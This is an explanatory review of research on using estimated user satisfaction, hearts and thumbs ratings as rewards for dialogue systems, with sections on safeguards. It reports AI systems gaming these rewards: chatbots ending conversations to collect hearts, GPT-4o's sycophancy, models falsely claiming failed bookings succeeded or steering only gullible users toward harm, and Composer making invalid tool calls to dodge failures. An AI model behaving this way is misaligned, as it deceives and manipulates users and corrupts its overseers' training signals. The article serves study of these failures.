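The higher satisfaction scores are weak evidence, because the estimator that produced them also supplied the reward. The success rates are more informative. Without input errors, a system trained on estimated satisfaction succeeds about as often as one trained on task success, although the estimator has no information about the user's goal.

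With errors, training on estimated satisfaction sometimes does worse than training on task success. In the experiment with the support vector machine, 4 of the 18 differences in success were statistically significant, and all four favoured training on task success. The largest was for Cambridge hotels with 15% errors. Training on the estimate instead of task success raised estimated satisfaction from 2.69 to 3.21 and shortened the dialogues, but it lowered the success rate from 79% to 66%. Choosing a system by its satisfaction score alone would therefore have favoured the less successful one.

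A better estimator seems to help. In the later experiment, the success rate for the same hotels and error rate was 96% with the success reward, 93% with the BiLSTM and 89% with the support vector machine. A reward does not have to be exact, provided its errors do not favour bad behaviour. The BiLSTM was only moderately accurate, with an average recall of 0.54 on unseen calls, but 94% of its estimates were within a point of the correct rating.

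Ultes and colleagues also paid crowdworkers to telephone the restaurant system. They trained policies on three rewards: whether callers found what they were looking for, the estimator's score, and the callers' own satisfaction ratings. All three led to similar success rates. Callers were slightly more satisfied with policies trained on the estimate or on their own ratings than with those trained on success, but with only two policies per reward, these differences could be due to chance. *User Satisfaction Reward Estimation Across Domains* (Ultes and Maier, 2021) describes the same approach at greater length.

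These systems had little opportunity to exploit the estimator because they chose among 16 to 25 kinds of action, such as asking for a price range or confirming a detail, and could not write flattering text of their own. Training on the estimate seems to have reduced repeated questions, which callers dislike too.

### ChatGPT's estimates as a reward

Hu and colleagues trained Flan-T5, a language model, to write its own replies, first on the replies in MultiWOZ and SGD and then with ChatGPT's satisfaction scores as the reward. The second stage raised BLEU from 19.2 to 34.3 on MultiWOZ and from 19.8 to 24.6 on SGD. The MultiWOZ gain is surprisingly large, since ChatGPT did not compare the replies with the reference replies that BLEU uses. BLEU is also a poor measure of dialogue quality.

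Five annotators then rated 50 replies from each of three systems on MultiWOZ. The new system's satisfaction ratings averaged 4.25, against 4.07 and 4.09 for two systems by other teams. This is encouraging, but the annotators did not rate the same system without the ChatGPT reward, so the difference may have another cause. Hu and colleagues do not report task success.

### Hearts and thumbs as rewards

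Meta's chatbot lets users mark a reply with a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a million examples to predict which replies would get one. Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of replies, so the researchers raised the share of these replies in the training data to 10%. Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained on hearts, the model's average prediction correlated at 0.95 with the change in real hearts, so it looked like an excellent way to compare versions.

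The researchers then used the predictions as a reward, together with a reward for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and one for safety (weight 0.3). They tested three versions on live users, each with at least a million prompts. The helpfulness figures come from the helpfulness reward model, not from users.

| Weight of the heart reward | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
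| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart when a conversation ends, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The trained system therefore began ending conversations unnecessarily, in one case in reply to a greeting. It also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts did increase by 28%, but that is about 280 more per million replies.

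Predicted and actual hearts rose together, so the prediction still held, but a heart became weaker evidence of a good reply once the system had learned to elicit hearts. Other signals of approval encourage different tricks. *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) describes a reward based on how likely a simulated user is to leave, and warns that agents may ask pointless questions to keep people talking.

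OpenAI had a more serious failure in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

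OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it did not publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs data. The evidence that its tests missed the problem is clearer. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in A/B tests liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. A/B tests that measure user approval are poorly suited to detecting a system that has become too agreeable.

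Data from Anthropic's assistant, Claude, also suggests that users sometimes reward replies that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a higher share of thumbs-up ratings in conversations that could undermine users' control over their own beliefs or decisions than in ordinary conversations. This is a correlation, and a classifier selected the conversations, but an accurate satisfaction estimator would reproduce this preference.

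### Manipulation of simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments that repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B, a model that already had safety training, on feedback from LLMs playing users. Because the reward was a model's estimate of what users would approve of, the results apply directly to estimated satisfaction.

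In one task, the system tried to make a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the system admitted the error. After training, the system often claimed that the booking had succeeded, tried to talk the user out of the trip, or carried on as if nothing had happened. This kind of training could therefore plausibly produce the false confirmations in the hotel example.

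In another task, users wanted support for harmful plans, such as taking drugs. The researchers made only 2% of users reward such support and gave those users backgrounds that suggested they were gullible. The trained system learned to encourage these users while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice. A team that checked average satisfaction or read a small random sample of conversations would probably miss this behavior. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to detect it.

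All the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made them approve of bad behaviour. They concede that one of their settings, in which harmful choices turn out well for the user, is unrealistic. The experiments show that training can find and exploit users who reward manipulation even when such users are rare, but they do not show how often real users would reward it.

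### Learning from what users write

Users also give feedback in their messages, for example by correcting a mistake. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied this feedback in two collections of real conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. Corrections and complaints were common in later turns. Praise was rare and sometimes misleading, since some LMSYS users praised the model for helping with harmful requests. Feedback was also hard to detect, and GPT-4o-mini classified only 55% of messages correctly as positive, negative or no feedback.

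The researchers tried two ways of training small models on this feedback. The first, which promoted replies that users had praised and discouraged those they had criticised, gave mixed results. On WildBench, a benchmark of difficult real requests, it lowered the score of one model, Vicuna, from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS data and to 24.3 with WildChat data. The second trained the models on criticised replies that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten using the user's complaint. It did better than training on new GPT-4o-mini replies to random requests in three of four tests on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, but worse in all four on WildBench.

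Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*) dispute the conclusion that user feedback is too noisy to be useful. They had models revise faulty replies with and without the user's complaint. In real conversations, the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. However, when only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, an LLM judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

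An LLM also decided whether each problem was fixed, and it agreed poorly with people on real conversations (κ = 0.24). The result is more reliable for faults the researchers planted, where κ was 0.81. For these faults, the complaint raised the share of fixed problems from 86% to 96% and from 43% to 78%, and the judge preferred the correct revision 55% and 81% of the time.

The two studies are compatible. A complaint such as "I said Friday" contains information that helps to repair a reply, but much of that information is lost when an estimator reduces the complaint to a score. An estimator that reads only the finished reply has the same weakness as the judge and may reward a fluent reply that leaves the problem unsolved. Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised replies but did not train a system on them, so their study does not show that the feedback also works as a reward.

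### Safeguards

Developers can combine several rewards, as Meta did, but they have to choose the weights carefully. With the heart reward weighted at 0.1, the researchers saw no repetitive goodbyes, although "bye" was still nearly three times as common as before. Fixing one way a model exploits its reward can also lead to others. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a model trained on a small LLM judge's scores learned to write overlong, excessively polite replies, and a reward based on length led to other tricks. These tricks worked less well on a much stronger judge not used in training, so a team can use such a judge to check for them.

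Filters can also make the problem harder to see. When Williams and colleagues used another LLM to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking system stopped claiming false successes but learned to discourage users from booking. Adding safety examples improved scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up 75% of the training data.

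Fresh feedback from users can reveal such tricks early. Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of live users and releases new versions as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages in A/B tests and that 2.3% more of the model's edits stayed in the code. The model also learned to exploit loopholes. It made invalid tool calls when a task was likely to fail, because the training program discarded those examples, and it asked questions to avoid risky edits. The team closed both loopholes, the second after monitoring showed a fall in the number of edits. This training works well for code because users soon notice errors, whereas a hotel guest may not discover a missing booking for weeks.

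The obvious safeguard for booking systems is to check task success during training. In the hotel example, suppose the team looks up the reservation after 30% of conversations and gives any false confirmation it finds a score of 1. False confirmations then earn 0.7 × 4.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.45 on average, less than the 3.5 for honest replies, so training makes them rarer. If the score is −10 instead of 1, checking 7% of conversations is enough. The check must also count abandoned requests as failures, or the system could learn to talk guests out of booking.

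Researchers have proposed this kind of reward more often than they have tested it. Ultes and colleagues suggest combining satisfaction with task success, and Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when a reply is also helpful, but neither team tested its suggestion. The automatic check that Bodhwani and colleagues recommend finds conversations that were cut short, but not false confirmations.

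Open-ended chat has no outcome to check, such as a reservation, so a team needs other evidence, like ratings that users give later. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight and would block releases over behavioural problems even if A/B tests looked good. However, long-term signals are harder to turn into a reward. Han and colleagues warn that it is much harder to predict from a reply whether a user will come back than whether they will give the reply a heart.
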